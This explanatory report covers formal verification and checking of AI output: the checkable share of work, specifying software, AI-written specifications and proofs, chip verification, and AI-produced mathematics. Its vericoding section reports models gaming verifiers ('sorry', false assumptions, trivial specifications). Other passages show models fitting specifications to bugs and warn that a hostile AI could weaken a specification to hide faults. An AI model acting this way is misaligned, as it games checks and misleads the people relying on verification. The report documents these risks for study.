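Suppose machines can check a share m = 0.2 of the work and people have time to check half of the remainder. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the AI doubles its output and the number of people stays the same, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. As output keeps growing, the share approaches m, or 20%. The part that machines can check therefore matters more as AI gets more productive, because it eventually makes up nearly all of the checked work.

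This part of Gan's work is theory that the occupational data do not test, and a mechanical check in Gan's sense need not be a proof. Gan does examine one setting where both the volume of work and the amount of checking can be observed, the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its organisers have maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021, even as submissions have risen. But since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers have reported less confidence in them, so strain on human checkers may lower the quality of reviews before it lowers the number per paper.

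### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the problem as one of cost. They compare what it costs an AI to do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on human time, on experience that takes years to build, and on how long an error can stay hidden. A programmer sees a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good investment and remains accountable for the decision throughout.

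Verification costs more the longer errors take to show up. In an invented example, an expert earns £100 an hour and has four units of experience. If errors show up after two hours, verification costs 100 × 2 / 4 = £50. If they show up after five years, or about 44,000 hours, it costs £1.1m. A firm with £1,000 to spend on verification can afford only the £50 check.

Catalini and colleagues define the verifiable share as the fraction of tasks for which automation costs less than a human worker and verification fits the budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what they call the runaway risk zone. They expect companies to deploy AI there anyway, because each company keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini gives the 2010 flash crash as an example of such hidden risk, because automated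 systems in financial markets failed in ways that people did not fully understand. Anthropic reports that automated trading and related market work at least doubled its share of Claude's API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026.

The verifiable share can differ widely from the coverage share. A chat answer that a person can judge in seconds counts as verifiable even without a formal specification. If the firm above raised its budget to £2m, the five-year investment would become verifiable too, although nothing about the investment had changed. Once a check becomes mechanical, such as running a set of software tests, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. They would presumably count running a proof checker as execution too. Their definition also weights every task equally, which has the same drawback as counting conversations.

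They argue that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check the results almost immediately. If so, today's usage logs overrepresent work that is quick to check, and longer tasks whose consequences appear later will make up a growing share of AI use.

Neither Gan nor Catalini and colleagues measure how many outputs have a formal specification or how much damage a bad output would do. Both quantities in the coverage formula therefore still need estimates, at least when the weight is expected harm.

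### Military, government and laboratory use

Public data show little about the uses that matter most under the definition of high-stakes. The Economic Index covers Anthropic's own products and direct API traffic. It would miss an army that used Claude through another company's cloud service or used a different model. It would include a ministry's conversations on the ordinary website, but they would be mixed in with everyone else's.

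Privacy rules also hide rare tasks. Mouchel and colleagues point out that one measure Anthropic builds from this data includes a task only if it appears at least 100 times, or in about 0.0025% of traffic. Planning a missile defence could fall below that threshold and count as zero. They also warn that low use of Claude for a task may only mean that people do it with another product, as lawyers do with specialised legal software.

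*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they have started to build tools to monitor the agents. Some of this work shapes the next generation of AI, which makes it high-stakes by definition. But we can't tell from this ratio how much of the work was code with a clear specification and how much was deciding what to try next.

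How much the missing data matters depends heavily on how uses are weighted. Suppose the visible uses have a coverage share of 40%, and the hidden uses carry a fraction h of the total weight. The hidden uses could be anywhere from entirely uncheckable to entirely checkable, so the true share lies between (1 − h) × 40% and (1 − h) × 40% + h. If uses are weighted by number of conversations and h is 1%, the range is 39.6% to 40.6%, so the missing data hardly matters. If they are weighted by expected harm, hidden uses by armies, governments and laboratories could easily carry half the weight. The range would then be 20% to 70%, and more transcripts from Claude.ai would not narrow it.

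## How much software can be completely specified

Even if an AI could prove every true statement about every program, the share of code that could be formally checked would still depend on how many programs people can specify.

A researcher at Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, illustrates this in *Specifications Don't Exist* with two imaginary alien invasions. In the first, the aliens will spare humanity in return for a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor). Humanity could manage this with enough money, because researchers have already verified a smaller compiler. In the second, the aliens want a verified web browser. Nobody knows what to prove, because nobody has a precise statement of everything a browser should do, and the researcher doubts anyone could write a coherent one.

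The researcher hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, the only obstacle to verification is the effort it takes. If AI greatly reduces that effort, missing specifications will become the main limit.

### Specifying a sort

"Sort this list" sounds like a complete instruction. The consultant Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, gives the usual definition of a list in ascending order. For any two positions i and j,

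i < j ⟹ out[i] ≤ out[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. The specification must also require the output to have the same items as the input, and even "the same items" needs care. If it only means that every item in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], and a payroll file with two payments of £500 loses one of them. The specification has to count. For every x,

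count(x, out) = count(x, in)

These two lines completely determine the output for whole numbers, but not for a list of employees sorted by salary, because two people on the same salary can come in either order. If the list was alphabetical to begin with, the user may expect it to stay alphabetical within each salary, and specifying that takes a third line.

Most specifications also have a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. The program must meet the output condition Q whenever the input meets the precondition P:

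for every input x, P(x) ⟹ Q(x, program(x))

Sorting decimal numbers needs a precondition that excludes "not a number", the special value computers use for the result of 0/0. Every ordinary comparison with this value is false, so no list of two or more items that contains it can be in order. But a precondition that is false for every input excludes too much, because every program then meets the specification, including one that does nothing.

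In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification whose precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program had to handle. Its output condition still accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, so testing only the output condition would have given the specification a perfect score.

### From tests to full specifications

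Few programs start with a specification as exact as the one for sorting. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, places the alternatives on a spectrum, according to how much of the intended behaviour they fix:

- Tests give the right output for particular inputs, such as [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2].
- Code contracts are conditions that a program checks while it runs, for example that the list it is about to return is in order.
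- Logical contracts state conditions for all inputs. Programmers write them in languages such as Dafny, and a verifier tries to prove them before the program runs.
- Domain-specific languages are small languages for one kind of program. A specification in such a language is so complete that a tool can generate correct code from it.

Lahiri also counts tests and contracts as formal specifications because a machine can check them, but only the last two levels allow the program itself to be formally checked.

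Code contracts are useful even though they prove nothing about future runs, because they can stop a bad output in any run. A sorting function that checks the order and the count of each item before it returns will never return a wrong list, though it may return nothing. Stopping like this would cause a delay in a payroll office, but it could cause a disaster in an aircraft's flight controls.

### Testing the specification

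Programmers can test a program against its specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. Lahiri suggests that a machine can help check whether the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, even before anyone has written the program.

To test whether a specification rejects incorrect outputs, a tool makes incorrect versions of a correct output. If the task is to sort [3, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3], and three incorrect versions are [1, 3, 2], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 4]. A specification that only requires ascending order rejects [1, 3, 2] but accepts the other two, so it scores one out of three. If it also requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input, it scores three out of three.

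Lahiri describes a case where this kind of check caught a mistake experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, requiring every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification strong, but the empty list satisfies it, as it does the careless definition of sorting. Across the evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

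The score depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. Comparing a new specification with an expert's earlier one is also risky, because the expert's may be wrong. Nair and colleagues examined a benchmark's reference specification for the area of a triangle and found a misplaced condition. The specification accepts an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

Often someone has to ask the user what the software should do, and the user probably can't read formal logic. TiCoder automates Lahiri's idea of asking about small tests instead. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and discards the candidates whose outputs the user rejects. Lahiri reports that in a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.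 The method also can't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share, which is a serious weakness if a hostile AI writes all of them.

### What a specification would contain

The Galois researcher's rule of thumb is that a useful specification is mathematically simple and describes what happens at a clear boundary. The system's designers and users also agree on it, and it changes little when the system changes. Some kinds of software meet these conditions much better than others.

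Cryptographic routines meet all the conditions for complete specification. A full specification requires a routine to follow the published standard, be memory-safe, and have a running time that doesn't depend on the key, since an attacker could otherwise learn about the key by timing the routine. The specification doesn't cover leaks through the chip's power use, and it can't stop another program from storing the key carelessly.

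Wayne says a compiler's specification is that it never miscompiles. This means that every translated program behaves as the definition of the source language allows, so someone has to formalise both the language and the processor. The specification doesn't cover the speed of the translated program or the clarity of the error messages, but flaws in these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

A parser reads a file or message and works out its structure. Its specification is a grammar that defines which sequences of bytes are valid and what they mean. Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen used AI agents to translate the prose standards for 20 network message formats into a domain-specific language, from which a tool generated provably correct parsers.

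The PDF format was much harder to specify. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it, with help from the association that maintains the standard. Most documents in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own slightly different way. The finished specification described neither what existing readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do.

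An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use the memory and devices. Engineers can specify a microkernel, which does little else, by stating the effect of every request a program can make, usually assuming that the hardware works. The best-known verified example is seL4. A general-purpose kernel is harder to specify completely because it also contains code for a huge range of devices, many of which have no precise description.

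Specifying a protocol also requires a model of the network. If several servers keep copies of the same data, the specification might require that they never settle on different values, assuming the network can lose or delay messages but can't forge them. Simple requirements can also hide many choices, which a team can settle only if it notices them. Wayne gives the example of a system that has to log all messages, and asks whether this includes messages that never reach it. The requirement also leaves open whether the same message may appear twice, whether the system may later lose it, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through.

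The core of a database is easy to specify. Suppose an account holds £100 and two people each try to withdraw £80 at once. The usual requirement is that the result must match what would happen if the withdrawals came one after the other, so only one can succeed. Another requirement is that a confirmed transaction survives a crash. But commercial databases also have many functions for dates and text, which differ between products and which customers' programs rely on. Speed is another problem, because a correct answer that arrives an hour late may be useless to a hospital.

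Tax, payroll and benefit rules look easy because somebody has already written them down. If a law taxes income above £12,000 at 20%, the specification is

tax = 0.2 × max(0, income − 12,000)

and a person who earns £30,000 owes £3,600. But this formula is also practically the program. The specification of a sort looks nothing like the code, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both. A misreading of the tax law probably would be.

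Separate properties can help to catch such a misreading of the law, but only if they are true. Even a property that seems obvious, such as that earning more never leaves anyone worse off, can be false. If the law also pays £2,000 to anyone who earns up to £20,000, a person earning £20,000 ends up with £20,400 after tax and a person earning £20,001 ends up with about £18,401, so a correct program violates the property. Some rules also depend on facts that no formula can supply, such as whether two people live together as a couple. A court can also change what the law means after the program has been proved correct.

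For a user interface, a machine can check that pressing "cancel" never sends a payment, or that an infusion pump displays the dose it will deliver, but not that a tired nurse will read the display correctly. The Galois researcher suggests that the real specification of a browser may be its user stories, short descriptions of what people want to do with it, and says these are very hard to express formally.

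Data pipelines collect records from several sources, clean them and combine them. A specification can easily require that no record disappears or counts twice, but a full one would also have to define what the records mean. If a hospital changes its unit for blood sugar, a normal reading drops from 90 to 5, and a pipeline proven not to lose or double-count records will still report healthy patients as emergencies. A rule that rejects readings below 20 would prevent this, but only if someone thought to include it beforehand.

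Code that calls outside services relies on other companies' promises. Suppose a shop asks a payment company to charge a card and the reply never arrives. If the shop asks again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it doesn't, it may never get paid. If the payment company promises to ignore repeated requests with the same reference number, the shop can prove that its code charges each customer at most once. But this proof depends on a model of the payment company's service, which the company can change at any time.

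People usually train a model because they can't write down the rule it should follow, so they can't fully specify a program that depends on the model either. Wayne's example is a program that should tell parks from birds. A programmer could explain the task to a colleague with example pictures, but the examples would not fully specify it. People can still specify limits for the code around the model. For example, they can prove that a dosing program never orders more than a fixed maximum, whatever its model recommends, although it may still order a wrong dose below that maximum.

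### Requirements that people discover in use

The Galois researcher thinks that the systems people can specify naturally are a tiny, unrepresentative niche. Clients who say they have a specification may mean two slides, or 7,000 pages of prose. When Galois finds that a system departs from these documents, the client often says the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When Galois asks which of two behaviours a client wants, the client may never have thought about the situation.

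In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that this will matter more as AI improves. Requirements are incomplete, people negotiate them, and they change as an organisation changes. An experienced programmer may notice a contradiction and ask about it, while an AI may choose one reading and produce code, tests and documentation that all agree with each other. They also warn of "specification overfitting", where a program meets every stated requirement but doesn't solve the user's problem. They draw on earlier studies and present no new data. An article in Communications of the ACM claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in the programs that implement them.

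Wayne's partial answer is that after a few rounds of trial and error, programmers presumably know what the customer wants and can start to verify that the software does it. They also know some things in advance, for example that no author wants a version control system to delete chapters of a book at random. This argument is convincing for single properties but weaker for full specifications of products that keep changing, because each change can make part of the specification out of date.

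The niche of software that can be completely specified can also grow. As the Galois researcher says, compilers and microkernels are easy to specify now only because people spent half a century developing the tools.

### Can AI write the specifications?

Optimists expect AI to draft specifications from code, tests and documents, so that people only have to correct them. Martin Kleppmann, whose article Willison (2025) discusses, predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream. Wayne reports in his newsletter, Computer Things, that Claude could take over tedious work such as listing every variable that a step leaves unchanged.

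AI can also find gaps in a description. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, 2026) describes a simulation built at IBM. Before any code existed, an AI reviewed the description and noticed, among other problems, that one formula divided by zero at the start. Correcting the description took 20 minutes, about a sixth of the time needed to correct the program by working back from its results. However, this was a single project, its designer had already built the simulation once, and the description was prose with some mathematics. When the description grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes left parts out.

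AI-written specifications often require too little. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 specifications of short Java programs that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by AI models. Of these, 22.7% placed no condition on the result. In one example, a program swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, but its specification allows "a" to become any uppercase letter. Only 35.6% of the specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

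A verifier's acceptance is therefore a poor measure of a specification's quality. In the same study, an older tool without AI got specifications accepted for 94% of the programs in one benchmark, compared with 68% for the best AI method. The tool fills in simple templates and deletes every statement that the verifier refutes, so whatever remains will pass.

Wayne noticed something similar in specifications that beginners had produced with AI. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, from March 2026, he describes one that defines a file as importable if it has a signature or if the policy allows unsigned files. The specification then has a tool check that signed files are importable, which is already part of the definition. He says that experts get better results from AI, and that his article might be obsolete within months.

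AI can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked three AI models to write specifications for 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. The models were given a description of each task but were not told that the programs were faulty. If a specification follows the description, the verifier should reject the program. Each model wrote a specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. In about 7% of all attempts, the verifier accepted the faulty program, mostly because the model had fitted the specification to the bug.

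The figure of a quarter may be too low for GPT-5.5, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify 42% of that model's well-formed specifications. A method with separate steps and feedback from the verifier raised the average from 25% to 29%.

For 500 correct programs, the verifier accepted 23% of the specifications that the models wrote from the code alone, compared with 18% of those they wrote from the code and the description. One task was to count the cells in a shape that grows layer by layer. With the description, GPT-5.5 defined the shape by its layers, and the verifier could not prove that this definition gives the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. Without the description, the model copied the formula from the program into the specification, so the immediate proof showed only that the formula equals itself.

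Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested how well AI models write specifications for 164 short programming tasks, with an average of 756 correct input-output pairs and ten wrong ones per task. An AI prover tried to show that each specification accepts every correct pair. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed, or 28%. Only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed passed the same test, so the model's low score probably has more to do with the prover than with its specifications.

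*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language for describing the designs of whole systems. With the best of four prompting methods, 56 of 650 attempts passed a model checker, a tool that searches a design's possible states for errors. One small model produced 14 of the 56. No attempt passed with the other three methods, because of technical faults such as missing modules. Nair and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that 85% to 96% of its specifications on one set of tasks were well-formed. But 357 of the 469 that did not pass the later tests ran into errors in the testing software, so the results don't show how many captured the intended behaviour.

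These figures will probably improve. Misu and colleagues found that three coding agents wrote better specifications when they received separate scores for the precondition and the output condition. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds from real Java projects.

Even an AI that writes specifications well can weaken one to let a hidden fault through if it also writes the program. Wang and colleagues saw models do a version of this with no apparent intention to deceive. People or independent tools still have to check the specification, and it needs to be short enough to understand.

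### A small critical core

People may not need to specify a whole system. In *a foundation for high-assurance solutions*, engineers at Galois recommend applying formal methods to the components that matter most. The first part of a specification also tends to bring the most benefit. Wayne says going from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%.

Suppose a hospital system has a million lines of code, and the 20,000 lines that limit drug doses account for 60% of the expected harm. Specifying only those lines would cover most of the expected harm with 2% of the code. This works only if the rest of the system can't interfere with them. A fault in the appointment calendar must not be able to overwrite the dose limits, so the separation between the two also needs a specification, which a verified kernel could help enforce. The dose-limiting code also needs correct input.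 If a nurse types a child's weight as 80 kg instead of 8, the dose limit will be ten times too high, even though the code meets its specification.

In many systems, harm can come from several parts. A wrong decision about a benefit claim may come from the rules, a misleading form or an out-of-date record, and a proof about the rules doesn't cover the form or the record.

### Ranges by class

Nobody has measured how much software people could specify, so every range in the table is a judgment. Each range is an estimate of the share of high-stakes code for which a competent team with AI help could write and agree on a specification within a few years, assuming proofs took no effort. The table splits mixed programs into parts, so a payroll system's formulas belong in one row and its screens in another.

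The right-hand column requires a property that is specific to the program's job and rules out some serious harm. If memory safety alone were enough, every class would be near 100%, because the Rust compiler already checks it for most Rust code.

| Class | Full functional specification | At least one useful property |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic routines | 85–95% | 95–100% |
| Compilers and parsers | 60–85% | 95–100% |
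| Kernels and protocols | 40–70% | 90–98% |
| Databases | 30–60% | 90–98% |
| Tax, payroll and benefit rules | 30–60% | 85–95% |
| Data pipelines | 10–30% | 80–95% |
| Code that calls outside services | 10–30% | 75–95% |
| User interfaces | 0–10% | 60–90% |
| Programs containing learned models | 0–5% | 50–85% |

The range for compilers and parsers would be higher without formats like PDF. The range for tax, payroll and benefit rules depends on how often officials can agree on one formal reading of the law. The figures for outside services are based on the assumption that those services behave as documented.

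Better AI could raise the left-hand figures most for databases, protocols and rule systems, where much of the remaining work is laborious or involves finding questions nobody has asked. It would help less with user interfaces, because people often don't know what they want from a screen until they have used it.

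## What AI can already prove in software, chips and mathematics

The ranges for how much code people can specify assumed that proofs take no effort. In practice, proofs have taken so much effort that engineers have verified only a tiny fraction of all software (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*).

### Proof by hand

The seL4 microkernel is the usual example of how much work a proof takes. Gerwin Klein and the team that verified it reported in 2009 that it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Their proof that the C code always meets its specification ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

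Excluding those nine, verifying 8,700 lines took 11 person-years. At that rate, the hospital system's million lines of code would take more than 1,200 person-years to verify, and the 20,000 lines that limit drug doses would take about 25.

The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware all worked correctly. It also didn't cover information that leaks through timing. (Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.)

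CompCert, a verified compiler for C, required less work. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, another language for formal proofs, with about three-quarters of those lines devoted to proof. He assumed that his formal descriptions of C and of the processor were right, and the proof did not cover the parser in early versions.

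Researchers at the University of Utah later tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of errors in other compilers, but the only errors they found in CompCert were outside what the proof covered. One was a model gap, in which the description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert could produce an instruction that the real processor didn't have.

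The American military research agency DARPA tested verified software against human attackers in its HACMS programme (2012–2017). Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, around seL4 and other high-assurance components. The attackers, who had easily broken into the original version, got six weeks with the rebuilt one and started with control of a part of its computer that ran ordinary Linux. They could crash that part, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's code had no full proof, so the result supports the idea that a small verified core can protect a larger system. However, the test used only one team of attackers with limited time, and a proof that programs can't interfere with each other doesn't show that the helicopter flies well.

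### How an AI writes verified code

An AI that writes verified code has to supply an argument along with the program. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. The program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in a variable called `best`.

Because a verifier can't try every list, it needs an annotation called a loop invariant, a statement that stays true at every step of the loop. It checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each step keeps it true, and that it implies the specification at the end.

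The AI's first draft might use the invariant "best is at least as large as every number seen so far". The verifier rejects the draft because it can't show that the result is in the list. After reading the error message, the AI adds "and best is one of the numbers seen so far", and the verifier accepts the new version.

Bursuc and colleagues call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept code that may have bugs. They gave nine AI models specifications with blanks for the program and the proof. A script looked for cheating, a verifier checked the result, and any errors went back to the model, which had five attempts at most tasks. These are the results that Tegmark, a co-author, presented in *Provably Safe AI* in November 2025:

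| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark quoted the right-hand column, which counts a task as solved if any of nine models solves it. That is reasonable here because the checker identifies the answer that works. Nine sanctions memos would help the minister much less, since no checker could pick out the best one.

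Dafny and Verus use a solver that fills in many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the person writing the proof usually has to supply more of them. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did badly in Lean mainly because their Lean training had concentrated on mathematics. Adding a plain-language description to the formal specification made no significant difference in the set of tasks where they tried it.

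### Short programs and weak specifications

Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, often a single function, and success became less likely as solutions got longer. In a set of 62 tasks on big-number arithmetic, which cryptography relies on, at least one model succeeded on 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts each. A kernel the size of seL4 is harder to verify than 87 separate tasks of 100 lines, because its proof depends on properties that all the functions must preserve together.

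The researchers expected the models to cheat. Lean accepts the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a Dafny program can assume something false, which lets it prove anything. The script rejected both and also stopped models from replacing the specification with one that is always true.

Copying from the specification is harder to prevent. For example, one task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification uses a function that turns such a list into an ordinary number, and requires the result's value to equal the sum of the two inputs' values. A program that could call this function could convert both lists, add the numbers the ordinary way and convert the sum back, avoiding most of the task. In Dafny and Verus, the researchers could mark such functions as existing only for the proof, so running code can't use them.

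None of this helps if the specification is too weak. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful outputs by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had mistranslated from another language. So roughly a quarter of these proofs were valid but did not prove what the original task intended. Researchers are working on this problem too, for instance in *DafnyCert* (2026), on certifying how strong a Dafny specification is.

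Tegmark's other figure, the rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, is for the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification. It overstates the improvement somewhat, because the 68% is for one model, Claude 3 Opus in June 2024, while the 96% again counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89% on the same 782 tasks. That is still a large improvement, cutting the failure rate from 32% to 11%.

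These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Benchmarks have also become more demanding. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) requires a model to write the specification, program and proof together from a description in ordinary language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. This is closer to what Klein's team had to do than writing isolated functions is.

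Tegmark's most ambitious example of verifying a whole product is the messaging app Signal. He said in his talk that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying it, and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. The work was still unfinished, and its significance will depend on the specification.

### Chips

Chip designers have used automatic proof for decades, partly because mistakes in silicon are expensive. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Intel then invested heavily in formal methods. For its Core i7 processors, engineers validated the part that executes instructions mainly by proof, which replaced much of the usual simulation.

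The most common method is equivalence checking. Designers describe a chip in a programming language for hardware, and software turns the description into millions of logic gates, rearranging them to save space and time. An equivalence checker confirms that the gates still behave as described. It gives both versions the same inputs and combines each pair of outputs with "exclusive or", which gives 1 if they differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the two versions are equivalent. For a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, a single proof covers all 2^128 possible pairs of numbers.

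Checking a chip's gates against an earlier version of the design doesn't require a separate specification, because the earlier version serves as one. However, if the designer's original description contains a mistake, gates that reproduce it will pass the check.

Property checking can catch some of those mistakes. Engineers write a rule, for example that two parts of the chip never send data over the same wires at once, and a tool tries to prove that the chip can't break it. This is harder because the chip has memory. A chip with just 100 one-bit memory cells has up to 2^100 states, and real chips have vastly more. Engineers therefore often check small blocks, or only the first steps after the chip starts. A proof that covers the first 50 steps will miss a fault that appears when a counter overflows after 65,536 steps.

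Equivalence checking is a routine step in commercial chip design. Property checking is less common because someone has to think of the properties, and most projects still rely mainly on simulation. Both methods can miss harm that no one has specified. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, worked on processors that calculated every result correctly. The processors guessed which instructions would come next and started on them early, which left traces in memory timing that let one program read another's secrets. The usual specifications covered the results of instructions but not their timing.

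Neither method depends on who designed the chip. If an AI rearranged a circuit to make it faster, an equivalence checker could compare the new version with the old one as usual. If an AI designed a new circuit from scratch, there would be no earlier version to compare, so people would have to write the properties to check.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where it has proved things that people had not. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, each with a Lean proof that the model wrote after finding the argument. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 problems.

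Fewer than half of these results have a formal proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, which would be about 156 of the 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure at the end of November, citing the repository.

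The gap exists partly because formalising an argument can take far more work than writing it down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes how an OpenAI model's 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used a deep earlier theorem that nobody had formalised. Formalising should take less work as the library of formal mathematics grows, since each theorem needs formalising only once.

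Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal in mathematical research. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could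 have issues".

The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. Such a low success rate is no reason to doubt results that a proof checker has verified, because the checker rejects every failed proof. If no checker is used, a convincing but flawed proof can end up among the published results, and this becomes more likely with so many attempts.

People can't check a proof if a company keeps it to itself. In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

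### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is too long for a person to read in a reasonable time and about 85 times the length of the seL4 proof in Isabelle/HOL.

A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an export of the proof that contained no executable code, in case the original files held something malicious.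 People would have to treat a proof from an AI they didn't trust in much the same way.

For the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to be correct, its steps must be valid and its formal statement must match the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once, which is true of the steps but not of the statement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says the Lean community compared the statement with the accepted definition, and that two independent tools matched the five main theorems to their stated claims. Some additional checks were still running on 22 November. The statement is short and uses standard definitions, so people can examine it closely even though the proof is enormous.

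A certificate can show that a theorem is true without explaining why. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had managed to understand a related AI proof from October, which made it unlike other recent AI proofs. A gatekeeper doesn't need to understand a proof, but mathematicians do if they want to build on its ideas.

### Proving the wrong statement

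A bank might want to prove that no customer can withdraw more than their balance. Suppose a programmer writes the requirement in Lean as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

and declares both amounts as natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero up. Lean has no negative natural numbers, so it defines subtraction to stop at zero. If a customer with £100 withdraws £150, then 100 − 150 = 0, and the requirement holds. It holds for every balance and every withdrawal, so the proof is easy and tells the bank nothing. The requirement should have been withdrawal ≤ balance.

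Errors like this are harder to notice in a research problem whose statement needs pages of new definitions. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Someone has to make this check for each of the roughly 156 formalised results before their Lean proofs can settle whether OpenAI solved the problems it claims to have.

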